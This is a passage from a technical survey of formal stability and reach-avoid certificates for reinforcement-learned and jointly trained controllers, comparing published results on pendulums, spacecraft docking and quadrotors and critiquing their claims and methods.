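Discounting causes less trouble when the cost is simpler. Suppose each step has a cost of 1 until the state reaches a target set that it never leaves, and 0 afterwards. Before the state arrives, the present cost is the highest possible, so it exceeds the weighted average of present and future costs. The discounted value function therefore decreases at every step until arrival, for any discount factor.

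*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a much more general result for systems with random disturbances. Its certificates, called Streett supermartingales, extend the idea of a function that falls on average to any task that can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually", "always" and "again and again". The task closest to stability is to enter a target set and eventually stay there.

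For that task, their first theorem gives a reward of 1 in the *absorbing* part of the target set, meaning the states from which the closed loop stays in the target set forever. The reward is zero elsewhere. The function W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − J(x), where J is now the expected discounted reward, is a valid certificate if

- the system starts in a set I that it never leaves;
- from every state in I, it reaches the absorbing part with probability 1;
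- the expected time to get there is at most some number H, the same for all states of I outside the target set.

W then falls on average by at least γ^(H−1) at each step outside the target set. W is the expected discounted number of steps before arrival, so the argument about costs of 0 and 1 applies to it.

This approach requires knowing in advance where the absorbing part is. That requirement resembles Lechner and colleagues' assumption that their target set is closed under the dynamics, and it assumes part of the answer to the stability question. Abate and colleagues' second theorem avoids this assumption by penalising each step outside the target set and discounting only those steps. It instead requires a single bound on the expected total number of steps outside the set that holds for all starting states in I.

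Abate and colleagues give a one-variable example, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + ω(t), with noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The state starts at 100 and has to settle between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1. It gets there within seven steps, so with γ = 0.99, a function that can never exceed 100 is guaranteed to fall by at least 0.99⁶, or about 0.94.

Abate and colleagues ran their experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with walls and unsafe cells. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight tasks, they took one fixed policy that completes the task with probability 1 and one that does not. They computed each value function exactly by solving a system of linear equations, then checked the certificate's conditions at every state the policy could reach.

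All eight successful policies received valid certificates, and the other eight violated the conditions. PRISM, an established program for verifying probabilistic systems, independently confirmed these results and calculated success probabilities between 2 and 83 per cent for the failing policies. On the task of staying in a target set while avoiding the unsafe cells, the failing policy succeeded about 11 per cent of the time.

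In a finite system like this one, the exact value function passes the check whenever the policy completes the task with probability 1, so a failed check proves that the policy completes it with probability less than 1. A fitted candidate's failure is less informative, because the search may simply have missed a better candidate.

The advantage depends on having an exact value function, and the experiments do not test one estimated by reinforcement learning. For a grid of 400 cells, PRISM can already answer the question without a certificate. The theorems also cover continuous state spaces, but Abate and colleagues leave experiments on these, using neural approximations of J, to future work.

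Approximating W accurately enough is likely to be the obstacle. If the slowest motion takes 1,000 steps on average and γ is 0.99, the guaranteed fall is only about 0.00004, while W can be close to 100, so an approximation error of less than one part in a million could hide it. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the guaranteed fall to about 0.37, but W can then approach 1,000, and reinforcement learning algorithms usually estimate value functions less reliably as γ gets closer to 1.

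## Proofs that a learned policy reaches a goal region

A *reach-while-avoid* task specifies an initial set of states where the system may start, a goal set that it must reach and an unsafe set that it must not enter on the way. For example, a docking spacecraft must reach its target without going too fast, but what the policy would do after arrival does not matter. Proving that a policy completes such a task is easier than proving asymptotic stability. It also avoids the usual difficulty at the equilibrium, because the goal set covers the equilibrium and the proof's conditions do not apply there.

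### Why a fixed decrease forces arrival

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a function V and numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that

1. V(x) ≤ β for every initial state;
2. V falls by at least ε in the next step from every state outside the goal set where V(x) ≤ β;
3. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.

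V must also have a lower bound, ψ. The proof that the motion reaches the goal is then the same as for a ranking supermartingale, except that V falls at every step rather than on average. V starts at β or less, falls by at least ε per step and cannot go below ψ, so the motion must reach the goal within about (β − ψ)/ε steps. Until then V never rises above β, so the motion cannot enter the unsafe set, where V is at least α. Requiring only that V fall at each step, with no minimum amount, would not be enough, because V could fall by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on forever without the motion reaching the goal.

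Mandal and colleagues define the task as avoiding the unsafe set at all times, but their proof covers only the time before the state first reaches the goal. For example, suppose x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1, with initial states from 0.5 to 1, the goal set |x| ≤ 0.2 and the unsafe set x < −0.2. The function V(x) = x for x ≥ −0.2 and V(x) = 2 below that satisfies all three conditions with β = 1, α = 2 and ε = 0.1. Yet from x = 1, the state reaches the goal at step 8, passes through it and enters the unsafe set at step 13.

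Asymptotic stability would rule out this behaviour. Losing that guarantee matters little for docking but a great deal for a pendulum that has to stay upright.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues took their task from a published set of aerospace benchmarks. A 12 kg spacecraft moves in a plane towards a target spacecraft, using thrusters that exert up to 1 N in each direction. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities. The goal is a square 0.7 m across, centred on the target. The spacecraft starts at rest in a larger square, and it must not stray more than 1 m outside that square or exceed a speed limit. The limit rises slightly with distance, from 0.20 m/s at the target to 0.23 m/s at the corners of the largest starting square they tried.

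They first trained a policy with PPO, using two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. The original benchmark policy had 256 tanh units per layer and started 150 m away, whereas theirs trained from 5 m away. They also simplified the observations and changed the reward to make verification easier.

In simulations of networks of seven other sizes, all but the smallest docked in at least 99 per cent of 4,000 trials. The share of trials that obeyed the speed limit ranged from 5 to 100 per cent, with no clear relation to network size. Docking took an average of 50 steps or more, too many to verify by copying the network for each step.

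Mandal and colleagues also tried two methods that do not alter the policy, and neither worked. One was to find a property, such as a shrinking distance to the target, that holds over a small number of steps. Counterexamples kept appearing close to the axes, where the spacecraft makes elaborate manoeuvres. The other was to divide the state space into cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could move to the second. If the arrows formed no loops and never led out of the region, the spacecraft would have to dock. Loops appeared even with small cells, because arrows from different states can form a loop without the spacecraft ever circling.

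### The policy changed during the search

The successful proofs used the usual loop of fitting and checking, but each round of fitting retrained the policy along with V, a network with two hidden layers of 30 ReLU units. Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks, did the checking, and each attempt could run for up to 12 hours.

The verified policy therefore differs from the one that PPO produced. The loop's training loss contains only the certificate's conditions, so nothing in it preserves fuel economy or other behaviour that the reward encouraged. Mandal and colleagues do not report how much the policy changed. They measure the success of joint training that starts from a PPO policy and give no success rate for fixed policies.

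Their first improvement to the loop is *filtering*, which fixes V at −10 in the goal set and at 1.2 in the unsafe set. The network supplies the values everywhere else. With β = 1 and α just above 1, the third condition holds automatically. Filtering also makes the second condition easier to learn, because without it an untrained network may give some goal states high values, and a step into the goal would then count as a violation.

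Mandal and colleagues ran five trials for each starting square, with and without filtering. The unfiltered baseline was their own implementation of an existing type of certificate.

| Starting square (distance from centre to side) | Verified without filtering | Verified with filtering | Mean time with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 hours |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
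| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |

The times include only successful trials. The only success without filtering took three hours.

A chain of several policies can cover larger squares. The first policy takes the spacecraft from a small square to the goal. The second starts from a larger square and only has to reach a state where the first policy's V is at most β, where the first policy takes over. Each further policy extends the chain in the same way. Every stage after the first succeeded in all five trials, and a chain of five policies covered a square extending 11 m from the centre to each side.

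Mandal and colleagues report that this chain took a little over 5.7 hours. That figure is the total time for the fastest successful trial at each stage, and it excludes all other trials, including three at the first stage that ran for 12 hours and failed. A chain that began with the 2 m square succeeded in every trial at every stage up to 10 m.

These proofs guarantee that the policy reaches the goal region, but they set only a very loose limit on how long it takes. The verifier checked that V decreases by at least ε = 10⁻⁷ per step, and V falls as low as −10, so the bound on the number of steps, (β − ψ)/ε, is at least 110 million.

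### Very high probabilities in noisy systems

When a system is noisy, a policy may be able to avoid the unsafe set only with high probability. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced a certificate for this case, the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability p, V must be

- nonnegative everywhere and at most 1 in the initial set;
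- at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe set;
- lower on average by at least some fixed ε after each step from a state outside the goal set where V is below 1/(1 − p).

V starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. The state therefore has a probability of at least p of reaching the goal without entering the unsafe set.

High values of p make this certificate very steep. For p = 99.9999 per cent, V has to rise from 1 in the initial set to a million in the unsafe set. A grid check that relies on a Lipschitz constant then needs an extremely fine grid everywhere, even where V is fairly flat.

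Badings and colleagues train a network W to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. In terms of W, the decrease condition becomes

log(average of exp(W(x⁺))) ≤ W(x) − ε,

where x⁺ is the random next state. This requires V = exp(W) to fall on average by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed amount. The safety margin for gaps in the grid is now also proportional to V, so the steepness near the unsafe set no longer dictates the margin elsewhere. In their worked example, with p = 99.99 per cent, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. With two state variables, that means at least 3,600 times fewer points.

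Their second improvement is to weight the units when bounding each network's Lipschitz constant. Computing this bound takes 0.0002 seconds once the code is compiled. LipBaB, a specialised solver, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound, but could then tighten it considerably. For one policy, it reduced the bound from 2.56 to 1.28 within ten minutes.

Badings and colleagues tested the two improvements separately on tasks with two state variables, starting from PPO policies trained with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. The table gives the highest probability at which at least eight of ten seeds finished within 30 minutes.

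| Task | Neither | Tighter bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | None | None | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain, but the harder layout needed both improvements. With both, the method also reached 99.9999 per cent on one task with three state variables and 99.99 per cent on another.

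Badings and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), SAC, truncated quantile critics (TQC, a relative of SAC) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) to train the policies that had no smoothness penalty. The required probability was always 99.9999 per cent. They tested each algorithm on 18 combinations of task (two linear tasks and the pendulum), training length (three) and setting of the certificate's loss (two). TRPO and A2C each succeeded in 17, TQC in 16 and SAC in 15.

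Every combination of algorithm, task and training length, including those for collision avoidance, succeeded with at least one of the two loss settings. The failures therefore probably resulted more from the loss settings than from the starting policies.

None of these counts is for a fixed policy, because the loop updates the policy as well as the certificate. The policy's learning rate is a tenth of the certificate's, which may keep the policy closer to where it started, but Badings and colleagues do not report how much it changes.

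### How wrong the model can be

The docking proofs assume that the spacecraft moves exactly as the equations predict. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, measured how much error such certificates can tolerate. Their method requires V to fall by ε at every state within δ of the predicted next state in each coordinate. If V has Lipschitz constant L and falls by at least m at the predicted state, the certificate tolerates any δ below m/L.

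Their baseline follows the approach of Mandal and colleagues, but they trained their own networks for docking and an inverted pendulum. They compared it with three kinds of robust training. The first caps the Lipschitz constant of the certificate V, and the second requires V to fall by an extra Lδ. The third, adversarial training, trains V on the perturbations within δ that raise it most. For each trained policy and certificate, they used Marabou to find the largest δ at which the conditions still held. They later repeated the experiments with five trials per method.

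| Training method | Pendulum, main result | Pendulum, mean of five | Docking, main result | Docking, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Capped Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Larger required fall | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

The paper's headline claim is an improvement of up to 4.6 times, based on its main pendulum result. The bound there rises from 0.0015 to 0.0084, an increase of 460 per cent, which makes it 5.6 times the baseline, not 4.6. Most of that gain is due to an unusually weak baseline. Averaged over five trials, the best method improves the bound by a factor of 1.9 on both systems.

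The pendulum certificates tolerate only small errors. At 0.3 radians from upright, gravity changes the pendulum's angular velocity by about 0.22 rad/s in one step, so a δ of 0.0042 allows an error of about 2 per cent in that term. The best robust method raises this to nearly 4 per cent. The docking certificates tolerate more: full thrust changes the spacecraft's velocity by 0.083 m/s in a one-second step, and the average tolerated error is about 10 per cent of that change with standard training and 20 per cent with the best method.

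For the pendulum with the capped constant, the Lipschitz formula guarantees a δ of only about 0.0012, whereas Marabou's direct check proved 0.0084. The formula's value is lower because it uses the layer-by-layer product, which overestimates L.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the policy together with V in every case, so the larger bounds may come partly from policies that steer more firmly towards the goal, not only from smoother certificates.

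In simulations, the baseline policies withstood random perturbations of up to 0.05 in every trial on both systems, far beyond their certified bounds. They often failed when an attacker chose the perturbations. With perturbations of up to 0.03, the baseline docked successfully in 41 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent for both methods that use a Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training helped less here, and at 0.05 it succeeded in only 17 per cent of trials, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline. However, the attacker chose the perturbation that most raised V, the policy's own certificate, at each step. A policy may therefore have scored well partly because its certificate was a poor basis for choosing attacks.

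## Pendulum and quadrotor regions when the controller is trained with its certificate

Mandal and colleagues let the policy change after their attempts with a fixed one had failed. For pendulums and quadrotors, many researchers have instead trained the controller and the certificate together from the start, which has produced the largest regions with formal proofs. The published sizes could serve as a benchmark for fixed policies, but they depend on much more than the controller.

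### A linear controller that starts from LQR

Chang and colleagues almost always use a linear controller, u = Kx, and their V is a small tanh network. They start V with random weights but start K from the LQR solution, because gradient descent has trouble finding a good controller from random gains. Training then alternates between fitting and checking as usual, except that each fit adjusts both K and the weights of V. To enlarge the region, they add an optional loss term that controls how fast V grows with distance from the origin.

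For the pendulum, training took 25.5 seconds and the final check 0.6 seconds. The conditions hold in a disc of radius 6 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. Chang and colleagues compare this with an ellipse of 6 by 0.1 for LQR and one of 1.75 by 1.2 for a sum-of-squares program. The disc's area is 113. The ellipses' areas are 0.5 and 1.6 if the dimensions given are diameters, as the paper calls them, or 1.9 and 6.6 if they are radii.

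These numbers exaggerate the gain, because the disc is the domain in which V decreases, whereas the ellipses are estimated regions of attraction. The certified region is only the largest sublevel set of V inside the disc. In the paper's plot, it is about three times the size of the LQR region. Wu, Clark and colleagues later reran the method in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) and obtained certified regions with an average area of 11, a tenth of the disc's area.

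In their sum-of-squares comparison, Chang and colleagues write that the sum-of-squares function passed the solver's complete check, but also that many trajectories escape from its region. The two statements cannot both be true if they refer to the same controller and the region is a properly chosen sublevel set.

The solver also does not check a ball around the origin, with a radius of 0.5 during training and 0.2 in the final check. A motionless pendulum at the edge of the smaller ball leans by 11°, which is too much to call "physically insignificant", as the paper does. The proof shows only that the pendulum ends up in the smallest sublevel set containing the ball, provided this set fits in the domain.

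Chang and colleagues compared their method only with LQR and sum-of-squares, not with a reinforcement-learned policy, so their results cannot show whether joint training does better than certifying such a policy afterwards.

### Neural controllers and the true equations

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai, Landry and colleagues made the controller a network too and replaced dReal with mixed-integer programs. These programs need piecewise linear functions, so they trained a third network to imitate the plant. The program finds the state in a box where the Lyapunov conditions are violated most. One of their two training algorithms adds such states to the samples. The other reduces the worst violation directly. It fixes the on-off pattern of the units at the worst state and differentiates the linear problem that remains.

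They verified the decrease condition for three machines:

- a pendulum, over a full turn and speeds up to 5 rad/s, in under three hours;
- a planar quadrotor, over positions within 0.75 of the target, pitch within 90° and velocities up to 4 (2.75 for pitch), in a day;
- a full quadrotor with 12 state variables, in three days.

In 10,000 simulations of the planar quadrotor with its true equations, the network reached the target 9,996 times and LQR 8,078 times. LQR failed where it commanded more thrust than the rotors could produce.

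The proofs apply to the imitation plants, not to the true equations. For the 12-variable quadrotor, the imitation had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred times that of the others, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. V sometimes rose along trajectories computed with the true equations. The quadrotor still reached its target, but this result does not follow from the proof.

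Wu and colleagues dropped the approximate model of the plant. They divide the domain into cells and bound the true dynamics between two linear functions on each cell, so a mixed-integer proof applies to the true dynamics. A fast gradient search finds most counterexamples, and the slow solver runs only after that search finishes. On the pendulum, training and verification took 8 seconds on average, and the mean certified area over ten runs was 61.

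Wu and colleagues limited the motor's torque to 6 N m. With the same limit, Chang and colleagues' older method certified an average area of 13 over ten runs, much less than the newer method. The average is low because only two runs succeeded and Wu and colleagues count each failed run as zero. The larger region had an area of 66, so the other must have been about 64. When the older method worked, it certified as much as the newer one did on average, but the newer method was faster and succeeded more often.

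For a planar take-off and landing craft with six state variables, Wu and colleagues reported a certified volume of 0.011 after 13 hours, but *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* identified an error in their code. The code was meant to skip a small cube around the origin, but it skipped every state with at least one coordinate below 0.1 in magnitude. That left 47 per cent of the box unchecked, including all nearly level flight. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training on this craft no longer finished.

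The training method in the same 2024 paper no longer uses exact solvers. It finds counterexamples by gradient search and runs α,β-CROWN only at the end. It also requires V to decrease only inside the intended region. Under the older requirement that V decrease throughout the box, gradient search always found violations for the planar quadrotor. Verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum and 1.1 hours for the quadrotor.

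In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) cut the quadrotor's verification time to 49 seconds and report a region 16 times as large. They trained on the verifier's bounds instead of individual counterexamples.

### Letting the box grow

All these methods fix the box before training, or enlarge it on a schedule that the user sets. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, let simulated trajectories determine its size. They use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov that describes the region of attraction exactly. For a closed loop in continuous time, let

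W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral runs along the whole future motion from x, and a and p are positive constants. If the motion converges fast enough for the integral to be finite, W is below 1. If the motion never converges, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. The region of attraction is then the set where W < 1.

In the first stage, a network V learns to approximate W while the controller learns to make V decrease. Li and colleagues simulate each trajectory for only a short time T, because simulating it to the end would be slow, and use V to estimate the remainder, much as reinforcement learning does with a value function. They draw training states from inside the current estimate of the region and from where V is near 1. Periodically, they enlarge the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit. The second stage searches for counterexamples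 and adjusts both networks to remove them.

The final check covers the band between two levels of V, c₁ and c₂, and the points where the region touches the edge of the box. It proves that every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one and stays there. For the pendulum, the smaller set has an area of 0.17 or 0.36, depending on the torque limit, less than 0.02 per cent of the certified region's area. Training took 23 to 51 minutes, and verification took under four seconds.

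In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) enlarge the box only after training. They first train a network to imitate LQR, fit V to it, and then train both together. Once a mixed-integer solver has verified the original box, they freeze both networks and check one surrounding ring after another until a check fails. They exclude a neighbourhood of the origin, so they do not prove asymptotic stability.

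Their best V is a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz network*, defined as half the squared length of G(x) − G(0), where the network G scales distances by a factor between μ and ν. V therefore lies between μ²/2 and ν²/2 times the squared distance from the origin. This makes V positive away from the origin by construction and keeps its level sets from becoming very elongated.

### Pendulum areas in the same units

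The pendulum in Gymnasium can be at any angle and swing at up to 8 rad/s in either direction, so its state space has an area of 2π × 16, or about 100.5. Lechner and colleagues certified their noisy pendulum within a 1-norm ball of radius 0.5, which has an area of 0.5.

Motor strength is easiest to compare as a multiple of mgl, the largest torque that gravity exerts. The table gives mean areas at two torque limits, the larger of which is Wu and colleagues' 6 N m. Li and colleagues reran the methods from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* and from Shi and colleagues to get the figures for both. The other figures come from each method's own paper.

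| Method | Area at 8.15 mgl | Relative to Gymnasium's state space | Area at 1.02 mgl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 61 | 0.6 | – |
| *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* | 71 | 0.7 | 217 |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli, original box | 132 | 1.3 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 488 | 4.9 | 306 |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli, enlarged box | 821 | 8.2 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 2,947 | 29 | 1,169 |

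A region can be larger than Gymnasium's whole state space because these papers treat angles a full turn apart as different states. A box from −12 to 12 radians covers almost four turns. The rod hangs straight down at both π and 3π, but at 3π the controller has to unwind an extra turn. One of Li and colleagues' boxes extends to speeds of 120 rad/s, or 19 turns per second. Much of the additional area therefore has little to do with balancing a real pendulum.

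The choice of box affects the results even when nothing else changes. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's enlargement raised the mean area from 132 to 821 with the same controller and V, so the first figure underestimated the policy by a factor of six.

The shape of V matters too, because its sublevel sets have to fit inside a square. Rounder sets fill a square better, and in single runs with μ = 0.5, reducing ν from 16 to 1 raised the area in the original box from 64 to 262. A more flexible V does not necessarily certify a larger area. A plain quadratic V reached 60, while four of the five neural designs that Ledesma Martin and Pauli tried averaged between 25 and 50.

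Differences in physical scale matter less for these pendulums. Without friction, small deviations from upright grow at a rate of about 4.4 per second for the half-metre pendulum in Wu and colleagues' paper and 3.9 for Gymnasium's rod. Measuring speeds relative to these rates would change the comparison by only 14 per cent.

The difference in motor strength matters much more. Gymnasium's motor can exert only 0.4 times the largest gravitational torque, whereas both torque limits in the table exceed the largest gravitational torque, so those motors can lift the rod directly from any angle. Converting units does not make these the same task, so the table can't be used to rank the methods for Gymnasium's pendulum.

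### Regions under tight torque limits

If the torque limit is above mgl, an ideal controller could cancel gravity and use the remaining torque to brake the pendulum and return it from any state, however many turns away. The largest possible region of attraction is therefore unbounded at both 8.15 and 1.02 mgl. The finite areas in the table depend on the training, the certificate and the box as well as the motor.

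Tightening the torque limit shrank the certified region by 60 per cent with Li and colleagues' method and by 37 per cent with Shi and colleagues' method, but tripled it with the third. A strong motor can do anything that a weak one can, so the increase must come from the training runs or their settings rather than the physics. At the tight limit, Li and colleagues' method succeeded in all five runs, while one of the others succeeded in two and the other in three.

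Weaker motors bring the task closer to Gymnasium's. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* includes a pendulum with a torque limit of one third of mgl, whose controller observes only the angle. A second network, the *observer*, estimates the speed, so the certificate has to cover two state variables and two estimation errors. In the two state variables, the box extends 72° either side of upright and to speeds of about 1.3 rad/s in either direction. Its area is 6.3, about 6 per cent of Gymnasium's state space, and the certified region cannot be larger.

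With a torque limit of 1.36 mgl, the paper used boxes with areas of 19 and 39. The hidden speed may partly explain why the region is small at the tighter limit, but speed is hidden in both settings. The region was therefore small when the motor was weak, even though the controller, observer and certificate were trained together. If a certificate for a fixed PPO policy on Gymnasium's pendulum covered a few per cent of the state space, that would not by itself show that the policy was poor or that freezing it had caused the small coverage.

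### Quadrotor volumes

The planar quadrotor's state has six dimensions, so doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 64. Because this makes volumes easy to misread, the table also gives the side of a six-dimensional cube with the same volume. Li and colleagues measured all three volumes with each rotor's thrust limited to 1.25 times the vehicle's weight (hovering needs half the weight from each).

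| Method | Volume | Side of equivalent cube | Strongest check reported for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* | 2.3 | 1.2 | Formal proof |
| Shi and colleagues | 45 | 1.9 | Formal proof |
| Li and colleagues | 6.6 million | 13.7 | Gradient search for counterexamples |

Li and colleagues' 150,000-fold improvement in volume corresponds to a factor of 7.3 in each direction. This is still a large gain, but they did not formally verify the region. For this quadrotor, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that motions never leave a smaller set, V ≤ 0.2. The proof covers a thin shell around the set and does not establish convergence inside it. In continuous time, the verifier has to bound products of the gradient of V with the dynamics, and these bounds become looser as the number of variables grows.

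Results for a single method also differ widely. The one-step method in the first row gave a volume of 103 when Long and colleagues ran it, in a box that appears to be the same size. That is 44 times the figure in the table, equivalent to a region nearly twice as wide in each direction. Neither paper explains the difference. If results for fixed and trainable policies come from different papers, the gap between them would have to be larger than this to mean much.

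*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* also certified a quadrotor that holds a constant height using six lidar beams. Horizontal position does not matter for this task, so there are four state variables and four estimation errors. Verification took 8.9 hours. Shi and colleagues reduced this to 0.8 hours and report a region 164 times as large, equivalent to a factor of 1.9 in each of the eight dimensions.

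For the full quadrotor with 12 state variables, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories from their estimated region, and all converged. A longer gradient search often still found states where V failed to decrease. Their evidence therefore rests on sampling, as does Chang and Gao's check of a 12-variable quadrotor. Dai and colleagues' proof applies only to an imitation of the plant.

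In these papers, every proof for a neural quadrotor controller involves training the controller with its certificate. None of the papers reports a formally certified quadrotor policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and then left unchanged.

### Which comparisons kept a policy fixed

LQR is the usual fixed baseline in this work. Chang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all use it, and *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* compares its quadrotor controller with an LQR controller whose thrust is clipped at the limits. Beating LQR shows the value of a nonlinear controller that accounts for those limits, but not that a reinforcement-learned network would be hard to certify.

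Wu and colleagues used PPO for a vehicle that follows a circular path, but only as a starting point for joint training. Ten runs that started from PPO gave a mean region of 9, compared with 8 for runs that started from LQR. The standard deviations were 3.5 and 3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues do not report a certificate for the PPO policy before retraining.

Two of the papers kept trained networks fixed while changing the verification. Ledesma Martin and Pauli did this when they enlarged the box. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* took Wu and colleagues' pendulum and path-tracking controllers, with their certificates, and proved larger regions by allowing the box to cut off the sublevel set. It also verified Wu and colleagues' cart-pole controller in 129 seconds instead of 448. These controllers had been trained with their certificates,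 so the results show how much a better verification method can help with such controllers, but not how well it would work on an ordinary reinforcement-learned policy.

The direct comparison for policies from reinforcement learning is still the one by Žikelić and colleagues, who certified frozen and trainable PPO policies on the same two-variable system. Chang and Gao's pendulum plots include one PPO policy with a certificate fitted afterwards, but their comparison changes both the policy and the certificate.

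In Li and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, every sampled trajectory converged after the first stage in all runs, yet none of the resulting pairs of controller and V passed formal verification. After the second stage, all of them passed. That stage adjusted both networks, so it is unclear whether the controllers needed to change. Repeating the second stage with each controller frozen would show how often a better V was enough.

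## Changes to training that make a policy easier to verify

Researchers who cannot certify a finished policy usually recommend replacing it with a simpler copy, a policy trained with the verifier running, or a small network with gentle slopes. Good evidence for each change would come from training policies for the same task with and without it, then running the same verifier on both. Several papers only explain why they chose a design. Mandal and colleagues, for example, write that they wanted small networks to keep verification tractable.

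### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pole leans by more than some angle. Each path ends in a fixed action or a simple formula for computing one, so a solver can treat the policy as a list of cases. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate a neural policy.

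VIPER trains its decision tree on states that the tree itself reaches as well as states the oracle visits, an approach taken from an earlier imitation method, DAGGER. A tree trained only on the oracle's states would not have learned what to do after its first mistake.

1. Run the oracle for several episodes and record its action in each state.
2. Train a tree on these records, giving more weight to states where a wrong action is costly.
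3. Run the new tree and record what the oracle would have done in each state it reaches.
4. Add these records to the old ones and train another tree.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds and keep the best tree.

The weight of a state s is the total reward lost by taking the worst action there and then following the oracle. It equals J(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where J(s) is the total reward from s if the oracle chooses every action, and Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a and the oracle chooses the rest.

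VIPER's weights keep the tree small. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER matched the oracle's perfect score with 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues then computed how far a state can shift before the tree changes its action. The computation took under three seconds per state for the small tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the large one.

Copying can also introduce faults. In a simplified version of Pong, a neural policy and the 31-node tree extracted from it both had perfect scores in simulation, but a solver found a starting state from which the tree, unlike the network, loses. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one node and proved that it never loses. They point out that the network may have other faults, which the proof for the tree cannot rule out.

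### The stability proof on the cart-pole

For the cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues first trained a network by reinforcement learning and extracted a tree from it. Both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable. The researchers explain that the reward required only that the pole stay up. The policies could not have been stable anyway, because they could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force and so could never hold it still. The failure therefore does not show that reinforcement-learned networks are hard to certify.

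The tree that Bastani and colleagues did prove stable was a copy of a different controller, iterative LQR, which uses the equations of motion to improve a planned path. The tree has one split and two leaves, each with a linear formula for the force. They took the formula from the leaf that contains the upright state and used sum-of-squares programs to find a quadratic Lyapunov function and the region where it holds. They replaced the equations of motion with a fifth-degree Taylor approximation, so the proof strictly applies only to that approximation.

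The certified region contains every state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of zero, so the pole leans at most 1.7°. Its volume is about 13 per cent of that of the starting set in the separate safety proof for the cart-pole. To save time, a plain LQR controller was used as the oracle wherever all four variables were within 0.05 of zero, so throughout the certified region the tree was imitating a linear controller that classical theory already covers.

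The paper's definition of the region also has a gap. It defines the region as the part of the sublevel set that lies inside the leaf, but a trajectory could start there and cross into the other leaf before it converges. To rule this out, the whole sublevel set has to fit inside the leaf, and the paper does not report whether it does.

Even a complete proof for a copy would not automatically cover the original, but it would if the two policies were close enough. In discrete time, suppose V falls by at least m under the copy and the two policies' actions differ by at most δ. If L_V and L_f are Lipschitz constants of V and the dynamics, V also falls under the original wherever m is greater than L_V L_f δ. Bastani and colleagues do not compute such a bound, and equal rewards do not imply one.

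### Running the verifier during training

The *reachable set* is all the states that the closed loop can reach from given starting states within a fixed number of steps. In practice, a verifier computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, trained policies by moving this larger set towards a goal and away from unsafe states. Their verifier did not supply gradients, so they changed the policy's parameters slightly in both directions, reran the verifier each time and estimated the gradient from the difference in results.

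They compared their policies with ones trained by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and verified after training. The verifier proved that their policies reach the goal safely, but returned "unknown" for the DDPG policies on both test systems.

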